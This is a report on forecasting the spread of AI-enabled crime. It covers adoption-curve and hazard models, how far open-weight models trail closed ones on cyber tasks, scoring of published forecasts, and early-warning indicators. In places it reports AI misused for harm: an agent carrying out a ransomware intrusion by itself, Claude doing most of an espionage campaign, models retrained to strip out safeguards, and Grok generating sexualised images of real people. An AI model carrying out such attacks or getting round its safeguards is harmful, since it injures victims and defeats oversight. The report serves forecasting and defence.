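Much of the remaining disagreement comes from definitions. INTERPOL's assessment counts AI used "in some capacity", which would include a fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email. The forum researchers wanted to know whether AI had changed who can commit a crime and how the business works. If every romance scammer in a country drafted messages with a chatbot but earned the same as before, INTERPOL could report widespread AI use while the researchers reported little change. Sexual images also contribute to the disagreement, because INTERPOL includes them and Dupont and colleagues left them out.

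Timing does not explain much of the clash, because the seven months that Dupont and colleagues studied fall within the year that INTERPOL's African survey covers. It matters more for intrusion, because the wide uptake of AI coding help began in January 2026, after both police surveys had ended. The forum members who complained of faulty code in early 2025 were also using much weaker models than those now on sale. Since January 2026, a newer complaint has become common on the forums, from people who have finished a program with AI's help but cannot find a way to make money from it.

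## Making the forecast

A forecaster might ask whether at least 2% of the business email compromise complaints that IC3 receives in 2027 will carry the FBI's "AI Related" tag. The share would have to grow 3.7-fold in two years. The forecaster can start by checking how fast other crimes grew soon after the FBI began counting them.

| FBI count | Period | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
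| Ransomware complaints | 2015–2017 | 2,453 | 1,783 | 0.7-fold |
| Business email compromise complaints | 2015–2017 | 7,838 | 15,690 | 2.0-fold |
| Losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud | 2021–2023 | $0.91 billion | $3.96 billion | 4.4-fold |

Only cryptocurrency fraud grew fast enough, so the base rate is one in three. With so few cases, one more would change the rate a lot. Laplace's rule of succession reduces this sensitivity by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives two in five, or 40%.

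The reference class is weak because the cryptocurrency figures measure losses, while the question is about complaints, and because part of the growth in business email compromise came from a change of definition. But the exercise still keeps the forecaster from starting at 90% because AI is in the news, or at 2% because 135 complaints seems like a small number.

The next step is to adjust the base rate for the specifics of this case. Someone who receives a well-written email can't tell that a chatbot wrote it, so much of the growth in AI use will go untagged. On the other hand, 2.2% of all complaints to IC3 already carry the tag, so victims of other crimes mention AI four times as often as victims of business email compromise. The first fact seems more important because most business email compromise still happens by email, so a modest cut to the base rate is reasonable.

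| Threshold for 2027 | Growth needed | Cases that managed it | Laplace's rule | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8-fold | 2 of 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 2% | 3.7-fold | 1 of 3 | 40% | 30% |
| 4% | 7.3-fold | 0 of 3 | 20% | 10% |

Another careful forecaster could defend 20% or 45% for the middle row. Giving probabilities for several thresholds is still more useful than predicting "a rise", because a bank that would act at the 1% threshold and a ministry that would act at the 4% threshold can both use the forecast.

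Forecasting whether a technique will spread at all requires other reference classes. Of the 27 criminal AI products that Dupont and colleagues found on forums, 6 (22%) came up more than twice, which is a weak test of spreading. For techniques that already have victims on several continents, the better class is the three comparison crimes plus fake antivirus software, browser mining and website extortion. Three of those six became large and lasted. A forecaster might therefore start near 20% for a newly advertised tool and near 50% for cloned-voice payment fraud, which already has victims on several continents. Both figures are probably too high, since obscure failures leave no record. A forecast of speed can start from the two to five years that the comparison crimes took to reach three continents once their preconditions existed.

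### Why early counts don't reveal the ceiling

The usual formula for an adoption curve is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀) / N₀) × exp(−rt))

N(t) is the number of countries affected after t years, N₀ is the number at the start, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate. While N is small compared with K, it multiplies by roughly exp(r) each year. Percentage growth falls as fewer unaffected countries remain, but the number of countries added per year peaks when N reaches half of K.

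Suppose investigators have documented a new technique in 6 countries, and in 20 a year later. If the ceiling K is 120 countries, the ratio (K − N)/N falls from 114/6 = 19 to 100/20 = 5. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of 19/5, or 1.34 a year. If the ceiling is 60, the ratio falls from 9 to 2 and the growth rate is 1.50. Both curves fit the two counts exactly, as does a curve for any other ceiling above 20.

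| Ceiling | Growth rate | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.08 | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 6 | 20 | 42 | 55 | 59 |
| 120 | 1.34 | 6 | 20 | 52 | 89 | 110 |
| 190 | 1.28 | 6 | 20 | 57 | 115 | 161 |

The forecasts for year 3 range from 30 to 115 countries, although they all use the same two counts. Forecasts with lower ceilings have higher growth rates, so a forecaster who looks only at the growth rate could rank the forecasts in the wrong order.

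A third count would determine the ceiling if counts were exact, but an error of two in the year 1 figure is enough to leave it uncertain. The curve gives 45 countries in year 2 whether year 1 had 18 countries and the ceiling is 120, or year 1 had 22 and the ceiling is 60. Police in a couple of countries could cause an error that size by reclassifying a case. The two forecasts would differ clearly only in year 3, with 80 countries under the higher ceiling and 56 under the lower.

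*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on predicting S-shaped curves, explains that early data carry a lot of information about the growth that drives the curve up and almost none about the damping that later flattens it. Researchers who fitted such curves to epidemics found the fit reliable only after new cases had peaked. In the example, the number of countries newly reached peaks after about 1.5 years if the ceiling is 60 countries and 2.2 years if it is 120. By then the technique has already reached half of the countries it ever will.

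*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, warns that S-curves fitted by software tend to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. It also shows American COVID-19 cases between March and July 2020 as two successive S-curves. A forecast based only on the first would have missed the second. Ransomware growth followed a similar pattern when Bitcoin arrived.

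The forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling from evidence other than the curve. For cloned-voice payment fraud, a forecaster can count the countries where companies send large sums by bank transfer and staff act on instructions given by phone. Ordinary business email compromise depends on the same transfers and had victims in more than 100 countries by 2018, which is a good reason to give the ceiling of 120 countries more weight than the ceiling of 60.

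### Starting alone and copying

The logistic curve assumes that every new adopter copies an old one, so it can never leave zero. In 1969 the American marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that also lets people adopt a product on their own, for example after seeing an advertisement:

new adopters per year = (p + q × N/K) × (K − N)

Here p is the rate at which non-adopters start independently, and q is the strength of copying, whose effect grows with the share who have already adopted. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with r equal to q.

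If the ceiling is 120 countries, p = 0.02 and q = 1.3, and 6 countries are already affected, the formula gives about 2 new countries from independent starts and 7 from copying over the next year. With 20 affected, it gives 2 and 22, so independent starts matter very little after the early stage. No comparable averages for p and q exist for crime, but for ordinary consumer products p averages about 0.03 and q about 0.38, which puts the fastest growth about six years after launch.

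When a company releases a better voice model, offenders everywhere hear about it in the same week, which raises p. When a seller starts renting out a working fraud kit with instructions, existing users can pass it to their contacts, which raises q. Early cases in countries with no connection to each other suggest a high p, in which case cases in neighbouring countries are likely to provide less warning.

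The Bass model has one more unknown than the logistic curve, so its ceiling is even harder to estimate from early counts. It is more useful for thinking about causes than for fitting to three years of data.

### Which country comes next

A curve gives a total but no names. To forecast the order of arrival, an analyst can estimate each unaffected country's chance of having its first documented case in the coming year. Statisticians call this chance a hazard, and a simple model for it is:

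yearly chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx + cn)))

The value of x is 1 if the country shares a language with an affected country and 0 if it doesn't. The value of n is the number of affected countries that have links to it, such as offender groups working in both. The constant a sets the chance for a country with neither, while b and c set how much language and links add. With the invented values a = −4, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the model gives these chances:

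| Country | x | n | a + bx + cn | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared language, no links | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| Shared language only | 1 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| Four linked countries only | 0 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Both | 1 | 4 | −1 | 27% |

The chance of a first case builds up over time. The country in the last row has a 61% chance of a first case within three years if n stays at 4, and 77% if one more linked country is affected each year. The country in the top row has a 5% chance over the same period. The linked country has about a 94% chance of having its first case before the country in the top row.

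Arrivals may still be hard to predict. Suppose 20 of 190 countries are affected, 40 of the rest look like the last row of the table and 130 look like the top row. The model then predicts that about 11 of the 40 and 2 of the 130 will have their first case within the year. It also gives a 91% chance that at least one of the 130 will have a case, although a case in any particular one is unlikely.

Adding up the hazards also checks the curve. Here they sum to 13 new countries in the year, while the logistic curves with ceilings of 60 and 120 give 22 and 32. Thirteen is one fewer than the year before, so growth would have stopped accelerating. Either the invented hazards are too low or the curves are too steep, and an analyst should find out which before publishing a number.

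To estimate a, b and c, an analyst takes a past crime, lists each country once for every year up to its first case, and fits the formula by logistic regression. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten arrivals per factor, so language and links together need 20. Business email compromise and ransomware have spread to enough countries for this. First cases are hard to date because police in some countries don't publish cases. Such a country would look untouched for years, and good reporting would then look like a cause of crime in the fitted model.

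The model also wrongly assumes that countries are independent of each other once x and n are known. One ransomware gang with a stock of hacked firewalls can reach several countries in a month, as The Gentlemen did in Asia and Latin America. Real totals will therefore vary more from year to year than the formula implies, so published ranges should be wider.

Source countries need their own version. A shared language with victims does little to predict where a scam centre will open, since its operators can hire people who speak it. For techniques that need buildings, x could mark countries where officials protect existing criminal businesses, and n could count the known groups with members in both places.

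### The same method for industries

For payment fraud with cloned voices, x could be 1 for industries where staff accept new bank details from anyone who phones, and 0 for others. n could be the number of affected industries that regularly exchange invoices with the industry in question. With the same invented coefficients, law firms that handle property sales (x = 1, n = 3) would have an 18% chance of becoming affected each year, and breweries (x = 0, n = 1) would have a 3% chance.

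The year in which known victims reach one in every 1,000 companies is a better milestone than the year of the first victim, because an industry with 60,000 companies will have at least one victim of almost any crime. The threshold is 2 victims among 2,000 hospitals and 60 among 60,000 manufacturers.

Attacks through a shared supplier don't depend on n, so they are simpler to forecast separately. If an industry depends on three large software suppliers and each has a 3% chance a year of a breach that spreads to its customers, the industry has about a 9% chance a year of being hit this way, on top of its ordinary hazard.

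### What AI changes

AI seems likely to raise the growth rate r. Fraudsters used to pass on their methods by working together or teaching each other, but a program that runs a phone scam can be copied thousands of times without working any less well. Fraud also takes less skill. INTERPOL reports that offenders can clone a voice from about ten seconds of recorded speech.

Translation could make it harder to predict the order in which AI-enabled crime reaches countries. If it made every country as reachable as one that shares a language with an affected country, the yearly chance of a first case in each unlinked country in the hazard example would rise from 2% to 5%. The 130 unlinked countries would then have about 6 first cases a year, up from 2. The country with a shared language and four links would stay at 27%, which would be about 6 times the chance of an unlinked country, down from 15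 times.

Neither change affects the ceiling much if offenders still can't collect the money. Suppose a shortage of bank accounts limits a technique to 60 countries, and after year 1 AI doubles its growth rate. The technique then reaches 55 countries in year 2 instead of year 3. Governments have one year less to prepare, but the technique still stops at 60 countries.

The same limit applies within a group. A gang that makes 20 fraudulent calls a month and succeeds with one needs one account to receive the money. If it can get two accounts a month and each lasts for only one large transfer, software that makes 200 calls and succeeds with ten can only double its takings, because the gang has no accounts for the other eight payments. So a forecaster should treat AI that helps offenders open accounts as a bigger change than AI that helps them talk to victims.

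The record so far doesn't justify assuming that all AI-enabled crime spreads much faster than older crimes. AI-written scam messages reached victims on three continents about two years after the first documented case, which is at the fast end of the range for older crimes. Cloned voices took up to six years, which is slower than that range, though the early tools were poor and the first case is doubtful. One to three years is a reasonable range for message-based fraud, and two to four seems safer for new uses of cloned voices and faces.

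Forecasters can also count AI's effect twice. A growth rate from 2024 and 2025 already includes some of that effect, because offenders were using chatbots by then. Only improvements in AI since then, or uses that hadn't yet caught on, justify raising the rate further.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Forecasts of intrusions depend heavily on when offenders can get a capable model that nobody monitors. The developer of a closed model, which customers can use only through the company's own service, can watch for criminal use and close accounts. Once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the copies. Forecasters can therefore roughly estimate when that control will end from how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

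*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) bases its estimate on cybersecurity test scores collected by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeat this figure in the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, so theirs isn't a second measurement.

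The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made a separate estimate. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

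| Measurement | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January–September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The last two rows use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap is widening again. The gap looks shorter for general ability, where Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A forecast that used the general figure for hacking would be several months too early.

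Projecting the gap between closed and open-weight models forward is risky. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in AI hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. A gap of four to seven months would have brought that ability to open-weight models between August and November. By Epoch AI's October figure, the best open-weight models were level with closed models from late March or April, which is too close to the jump to show whether they had gained the new ability.

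A model's release also doesn't mean that criminals are using it. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so the results overstate how well every model would do against a defended network. Offenders need computing power and someone who can set the model up, although the cost is low. At advertised prices, a long test run cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Offenders don't have to wait for open-weight models, because some already misuse closed ones, as Anthropic's cases show. Most forum members want help with ordinary code, and the open-weight models of 2025 would probably be good enough for members with the patience to run them.

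A forecaster can add these delays together to get a date range. For example, if a closed model first shows a useful hacking skill in January 2027, open-weight models might match it between May and August. If offenders then need three to twelve months to turn it into a tool that others can rent, the first sale would fall between August 2027 and August 2028. Most of that uncertainty comes from how long offenders take to build the tool. The gap between closed and open-weight models can't be used to forecast the spread of cloned voices or scam messages, since AISI tested only cybersecurity.

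### Updating

Forecasters should change a probability when they get evidence that is more likely in one future than in another. In the earlier example of a technique that spread from 6 countries to 20, suppose an analyst considers ceilings of 60 and 120 countries equally likely. The two curves predict 42 and 52 countries in year 2, and the actual count is 48. If such counts are typically off by about five, a count of 48 is 1.7 times as likely under the higher ceiling, which raises that ceiling's probability from 50% to 63%. A count of 55 would have raised it to 97%.

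The forecast for year 3 is now 89 countries with 64% probability and 55 with 36% probability. The average is 77, but neither curve is close to that in year 3, so the analyst should publish both 89 and 55 with their probabilities.

News is harder to convert into odds. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses a run of critical software flaws in October 2026, nicknamed "Black October", and a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert points out that such companies have a long history of thefts, so another is weak evidence that AI is causing new harm. The flaws are ambiguous evidence too, because more are found when either criminals or defenders use AI to look for them. An analyst might judge such a month twice as likely if AI-assisted intrusion were spreading quickly as if it weren't. That would raise a 20% probability of rapid spread to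 33%, but it shouldn't change a forecast about cloned voices.

The forecast for the FBI's tag can be updated in spring 2027, when the bureau should publish its 2026 figures. If the share is 1.1%, it will have doubled in a year and will need to nearly double again to reach the 2% threshold, so 50% would be a fair new estimate of its doing so. A share of 0.6% would justify cutting the estimate to about 5%. Writing down these updates beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome figure.

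### Scoring

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts in 1950. In its common form, the Brier score for one question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gave 30% scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The final score is the average over all questions.

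Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten countries a 27% chance of having its first case that year, and three of them did. The forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.21. Another forecaster who gave each country 10% would score 0.25, the same as one who gave each country 50%.

Rare events need separate scoring. If 2 of 100 unlinked countries have a first case, the model, which gave each a 1.8% chance, scores 0.0196. A forecaster who gave each 0% scores 0.0200, which is almost as good even though two of the events they ruled out happened. Scoring these countries together with the linked ones would also make any forecaster look good, because most of the questions would be easy. It is fairer to compare the model with a forecaster who gave every country in the group its base rate.

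One result can't show whether a forecaster is accurate, since an event given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. The tag question will produce only one score, in 2028. A hazard model produces about 170 forecasts a year, one for each unaffected country, so an analyst can find out much sooner whether about a quarter of the countries given roughly a 25% chance of a first case go on to have one.

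### Published forecasts

Most public forecasts of AI-enabled crime can't be scored this way. For example, in February 2019 researchers at University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, police and government for two days to rate possible AI crimes over the next 15 years. Small groups sorted the crimes by how much harm they would do, how much criminals would profit, how achievable they were and how hard they would be to stop. Of 18 categories, the groups ranked fake audio and video of people highest and art forgery lowest.

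The participants' top choice, impersonation, now looks like a good one. The British energy firm lost its €220,000 to a suspected cloned voice that same year. But the participants thought impersonation for money would be easiest against individuals, and some of the largest known thefts since have been from companies. They also rated driverless vehicles used as weapons among the six most worrying crimes, and it is too early to call that wrong because the forecast period runs to 2034.

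The sorting method produces a ranking that can't be scored for accuracy, because it has no probabilities or dates. Participants placed crimes on a grid with one slot at each end and four in the middle, which forced a spread of ratings even if every crime was likely or every crime was far-fetched. A police force can use the ranking to decide what to study first, but not to estimate how many cases to expect.

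The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes much closer to a testable forecast. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, uses terms such as "unlikely" for fixed ranges of probability, in this case roughly 25–35%. It rates fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks as "unlikely to 2027". Taken as 30%, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.09 if no such attack occurs and 0.49 if one does.

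Someone would first have to define "advanced" and "fully automated", and decide whether the period ends at the start or the end of 2027. For example, six months later Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Most readers would say that this falls short of full automation, but they would disagree about a campaign in which it did 98%.

Other statements in the assessment are almost impossible to get wrong. The NCSC says it is "highly likely" that criminal use of AI will increase by 2027 as the rest of society adopts it, but any increase, however small, would make that true. It also gives a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag or stay as they are, so the forecast no longer applies if defences improve.

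The NCSC's earlier forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered two years, which have now passed. The NCSC's announcement said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks. Attacks did increase, judging by the count of ransomware victims on leak sites. But ransomware was growing before chatbots existed, and leak sites don't show whether a gang used AI, so a count of attacks can't settle whether AI caused the increase. The forecast would have been easier to check if it had given numbers for attacks and for the share of investigated cases with evidence of AI use.

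*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, May 2026) forecasts how AI agents will affect companies over three periods.

| Period | Koch's forecast for attackers |
|---|---|
| 0–6 months | More convincing phishing, faster use of stolen passwords and newly published flaws |
| 6–18 months | Partly automated searches for targets, better impersonation of and to helpdesks, attacks on companies' own AI agents |
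| 18–36 months | Criminal services that package AI agents, so that more offenders can run attacks with many steps |

Koch expects most criminals to buy packaged tools and few to become expert hackers, which fits what the forum studies found. The order of the periods is also plausible, since it runs from improving old methods to selling new ones. But Koch gives no probabilities or measures for these predictions. The first period ended in November 2026, and there is no agreed way to judge whether phishing became "more convincing". The dates also don't match, because the title period is 2026 to 2028 while 36 months from May 2026 ends in May 2029. Koch also draws on the NCSC's assessment, so averaging the two counts some evidence twice.

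The forecast for the last period would be easy to fix. A forecaster could ask whether, by 31 May 2029, two security companies will each have documented at least ten attacks by different customers of one such service. Forecasts on that question could be graded with a Brier score.

INTERPOL looks further ahead than the NCSC or Koch. For its 2026 fraud assessment, it asked member countries how fraud would change in their country over the next three to five years, on a six-step scale from "no longer exist" to "increase significantly". They also rated the likely harm to the economy, society, health, government and security. INTERPOL weighted the answers, rated the global risk "high" and expected it to escalate significantly, mainly because AI is becoming easier to get and fraud is cheap to start.

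The regional results are hard to interpret. African countries rated their overall risk as high, while countries in the Americas and in Asia and the Pacific rated theirs as moderate, although they expect fraud to increase. Since INTERPOL doesn't publish the weights, outsiders can't tell how it turned the answers into a risk level. No future figure could prove a rating of "high" wrong. The respondents are police, who may expect more fraud because they see it every day, and who may gain budget by predicting it. INTERPOL also uses the unreliable 4.5-fold profit estimate as a basis for expecting AI-enabled fraud to expand.

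The survey could become a good forecast with little extra work, because INTERPOL already has each country's answer. If it published them, anyone could check in 2029 whether recorded fraud had grown faster in the countries that chose "increase significantly" than in those that chose "stabilize". Better reporting would distort some of the national figures, but the comparison would at least test whether police forces can tell which countries will be hit hardest.

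## Choosing early-warning indicators

The FBI will probably publish its next count of complaints that mention AI in spring 2027. A forecaster who wants to update sooner needs signs that appear before the losses. A technique usually passes through four stages on its way to causing widespread harm: a model can do the task, someone sells a tool, offenders try it on victims, and banks or police record losses. Signs from the early stages leave more time to prepare, but they produce more false alarms because many techniques fail at a later stage.

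In a ransomware attack disclosed in July 2026, an AI agent stole passwords, moved through the victim's network and encrypted files with nobody directing the technical work, according to the security company Sysdig, which named the case JadePuffer. But the operation had no reliable way for the victim to pay, according to TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026). Ransomware was in a similar position in 1996, when the encryption was ready but Bitcoin would not launch for another 13 years.

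| Stage | Indicator | Who holds the data | Likely lead time before widespread harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can do the task | Misuse tests | Government institutes, AI developers | Six months to several years |
| A tool is on sale | Prices of services that get round safeguards | Security firms, forum archives | Months |
| A tool is on sale | Forum and Telegram adverts | Security firms, forum archives | Up to a year, sometimes none |
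| Attempts appear | Recruitment of multilingual scam workers | Job sites, Telegram, migration agencies | Two to six months |
| Attempts appear | Account bans | AI developers | Weeks to months |
| Losses are recorded | Bank reports that mention deepfakes | Government financial crime units | Little, but up to a year ahead of annual statistics |
| Losses are recorded | AI incident databases | OECD, non-profit groups | Years for a first case, none for a count |

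The lead times are rough estimates, because researchers have measured hardly any of them.

### Tests of what models can do

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, tested 14 language models for the UK AI Security Institute on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each test gave a model 12 fixed requests, two for each of six stages from planning the crime to scaling it up. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 6, where 4 or more meant that an offender could use the material immediately.

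Of all answers, 5.6% scored 4 or more. The share was 22.5% for "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. Repeating the same requests on each new open-weight model would show whether the share of answers scoring 4 or more is rising.

A model can score low because it refused or because it lacked the ability, so uncensored models are a better guide to what offenders could eventually get. The tests cover only text, so they can't track voice cloning. They also don't measure whether offenders want the help, which many fraudsters may not need because they already have scripts that work.

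The lead time is easiest to estimate for hacking. Adding the time open-weight models lag behind closed ones to the time offenders need to build a tool gives 7 to 19 months between a closed model's test result and the tool's first sale.

### Prices and adverts

In 2023 a forum member was selling fake nude images of real women at $1 each, or $75 for 90. Customers paid because ordinary AI models refused to make them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* suggests tracking such prices as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. A price falling towards zero would mean that the safeguards had become easy to get round.

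Archived adverts offer a way to test whether prices measure safeguards. In early 2026 Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, began producing sexualised images of real people for ordinary users. If prices do measure safeguards, the adverts should show a sharp drop at about that time.

Prices of tools that defeat identity checks matter more for fraud, because offenders need bank accounts. TRM Labs found one seller offering a fake face for a single operator at roughly $500 and a one-year deepfake package at about $3,000. Forecasters should record sales as well as prices, because if prices fall while sales rise, the tool has probably become cheaper to supply, but if both fall, customers are losing interest.

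Data on adverts is easier to collect than data on sales. Dupont and colleagues propose live monitoring of forums, with software that would identify products likely to catch on and people adapting AI in new ways. Much of the data already exists. In November 2025 Flare Systems was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from forums and criminal markets, and covered more than 87,000 Telegram channels. One of the proposal's three authors works for Flare, which could sell such a service.

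Some of the posts come from undercover analysts, and Dupont and colleagues suggest that police flood criminal markets with fake AI products to destroy buyers' trust. That might slow the technique's spread, but it would also make the advert count useless as an indicator unless police told the analysts which products were fake.

*All the Pieces Matter!* is one of the few studies to measure the delay. On the forum Dread, the bank-fraud board had its first post about AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the money-laundering board had its first after 27 months. The study presents these figures as preliminary estimates of how much warning the hacking board can give.

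These estimates are weak because the two boards had only three and five AI-related posts and comments. The bank fraud board is also a tenth the size of the hacking board, so its first mention of AI would probably come later even if its members were just as interested. AI-enabled fraud can occur before forum members discuss it, as when Arup's employee sent the $25 million in January 2024, four months before anyone mentioned AI on the bank fraud board.

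### Recruitment of scam workers

A scam centre that advertises for Norwegian speakers is probably planning to target Norwegians. The recruits must travel, learn the script and spend weeks gaining a victim's trust, so the adverts might appear two to six months before the first large losses and more than a year before those losses reach annual statistics. Job sites, messaging apps and migration agencies each hold part of the evidence.

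Legitimate call centres also hire Norwegian speakers, so an analyst needs other clues, such as an employer that pays for flights but won't give an address. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, an intergovernmental body, has published a report with indicators for spotting scam hubs earlier (APG, 2026).

If a scam centre replaces its Norwegian speakers with a language model, its job adverts for Norwegian speakers will disappear just as it becomes able to contact more Norwegians. AI developers could detect the change because they would see more scam messages in Norwegian. A fall in adverts is therefore a good sign only if developers' records also show a fall in these messages.

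### Account bans

AI developers can see attempted crimes before any victim complains, but the figures they publish are too broad to track those attempts. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The count was 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

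Anthropic's bans rose eightfold in six months, but crime may not have risen as much. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by offence, and its description of them has widened. In August 2025 the description covered only breaches of the usage policy, but by January 2026 it also covered breaches of commercial terms and use from countries where the service isn't available. Better detection and more users would also raise the count. Bans may now catch more innocent people, since 11% of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026, up from 4% in late 2024.

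*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives more detail on a much smaller group of offenders, the users of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned (Anthropic, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026), so a later study of 1,600 accounts would not show that hacking had doubled.

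A more useful figure would be monthly fraud bans per million active users, separated by message language. Publishing it quickly would also help. Anthropic updated its figures for January to June 2026 in late July, so a ban from early January appeared in them more than six months after it happened.

### Bank reports that mention deepfakes

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, usually within 30 days of noticing them. FinCEN (2024) noted that reports describing suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023. Many involved forged identity documents meant to get past a bank's checks. FinCEN asked banks to include a fixed phrase in these reports so its analysts could find them.

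Banks' reports of fakes used to open accounts track the step that probably limited business email compromise. A rise in these reports could therefore warn, before the fraud itself grows, that offenders are finding ways to cash out. But FinCEN's alert gives no count, and banks can report only the fakes they notice.

Growth just after such a request may also be misleading, because banks are still learning what to report. FinCEN reviewed nearly 34,000 reports of suspected investment scams, which grew by an average of 10.9% a month, according to the ABA Banking Journal. At that pace, reports would rise 3.5-fold in a year, while the losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud recorded by the FBI grew by at most 54% in any year from 2023 to 2025.

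Much of the difference probably comes from banks getting better at recognising the scam. A general increase in reporting can't explain it, since suspicious activity reports of every kind rose only 9%, from 4.3 million in the 2022 financial year to 4.7 million in 2024 (FinCEN, 2025). A forecaster should probably ignore the first year of growth after FinCEN introduces a new phrase.

### AI incident databases

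The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects press reports much as the OECD's monitor does. Both are free and can add a case within days of the news. They are most useful for dating milestones, such as the first known victim on a continent. The suspected voice clone at the British energy firm made the news in 2019, more than four years before the Arup fraud, so a database could have given early warning. But a single doubtful case would hardly have justified expensive precautions.

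Incident counts are much less useful because they follow news coverage. Mai and colleagues also note that incident reports rarely name the AI model or explain how existing defences performed. Without the model's name, a forecaster can't tell whether an offender bypassed a developer's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none.

### A composite index

TRM Labs combines many indicators into one score for how deeply AI has entered crimes involving cryptocurrency. The overall score rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams score highest, followed by hacking and ransomware, and drug dealing scores lowest. The company sells investigation software to more than 600 government agencies and financial institutions, so it benefits when they believe criminals are adopting AI quickly.

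TRM Labs scores each type of crime on prevalence (the share of known activity that involves AI), breadth (how many stages of the crime use AI) and sophistication. Where it can't measure AI use directly, its experts decide the score. Its description of the method doesn't give the weights of the three parts.

The headline figure, a 40% rise year on year, matches the index's growth from 28 to 54 over two years. Because the points partly reflect opinion, this doesn't mean that AI-enabled crime grew 40% a year. Two of the index's three parts may also be unable to fall. A capability counts for a given year if a dated source shows it existed by then, so a method documented in 2024 would still count in 2026 even if offenders had abandoned it. A forecaster therefore couldn't use the index to tell when adoption had reached a ceiling.

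Breadth and sophistication may be poor measures of danger too. Guru and colleagues question whether an attacker's technical skill or range of techniques shows how much risk they pose. Their evidence concerns individual hackers, while the index scores whole types of crime. Still, a simple method used by thousands of people can do more harm than an advanced one used by ten.

Some of the data behind the index are more useful than the score. Mentions of AI in scam reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022, but TRM Labs attributes roughly half of the increase to victims who used tools such as ChatGPT to check a suspected scam. Reports in which AI was part of the scam grew about 13-fold. These still include fake investments that only claim to use AI, and 17% of the cryptocurrency scams with active websites claim to sell AI products.

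### Testing the signs on past crimes

The table shows how much warning these signs would have given of the three comparison crimes. For ransomware, it measures from September 2013, when CryptoLocker appeared. For business email compromise, it measures from December 2014, when the FBI had its first count of losses. For pig-butchering scams, it uses 2021, the first year with a separate American total for cryptocurrency investment fraud.

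| Sign | Ransomware | Business email compromise | Pig-butchering scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shows that the technique is possible | 17 years before | No datable sign | No datable sign |
| A new way to collect payment appears | Over 4 years before | None needed | Years before, with cryptocurrency |
| Early cases | About 9 years before, with Gpcode | About 5 years before, in unsorted complaints | 2 years before, in China |
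| First sale as a service | 20 months after, or about a year before if Reveton counts | Over 2 years after | Same year |
| Recruitment of workers | After, with the first affiliates | No datable change | About the same time |
| FinCEN asks banks to flag the crime | 7 years after | 21 months after | About 2 years after |

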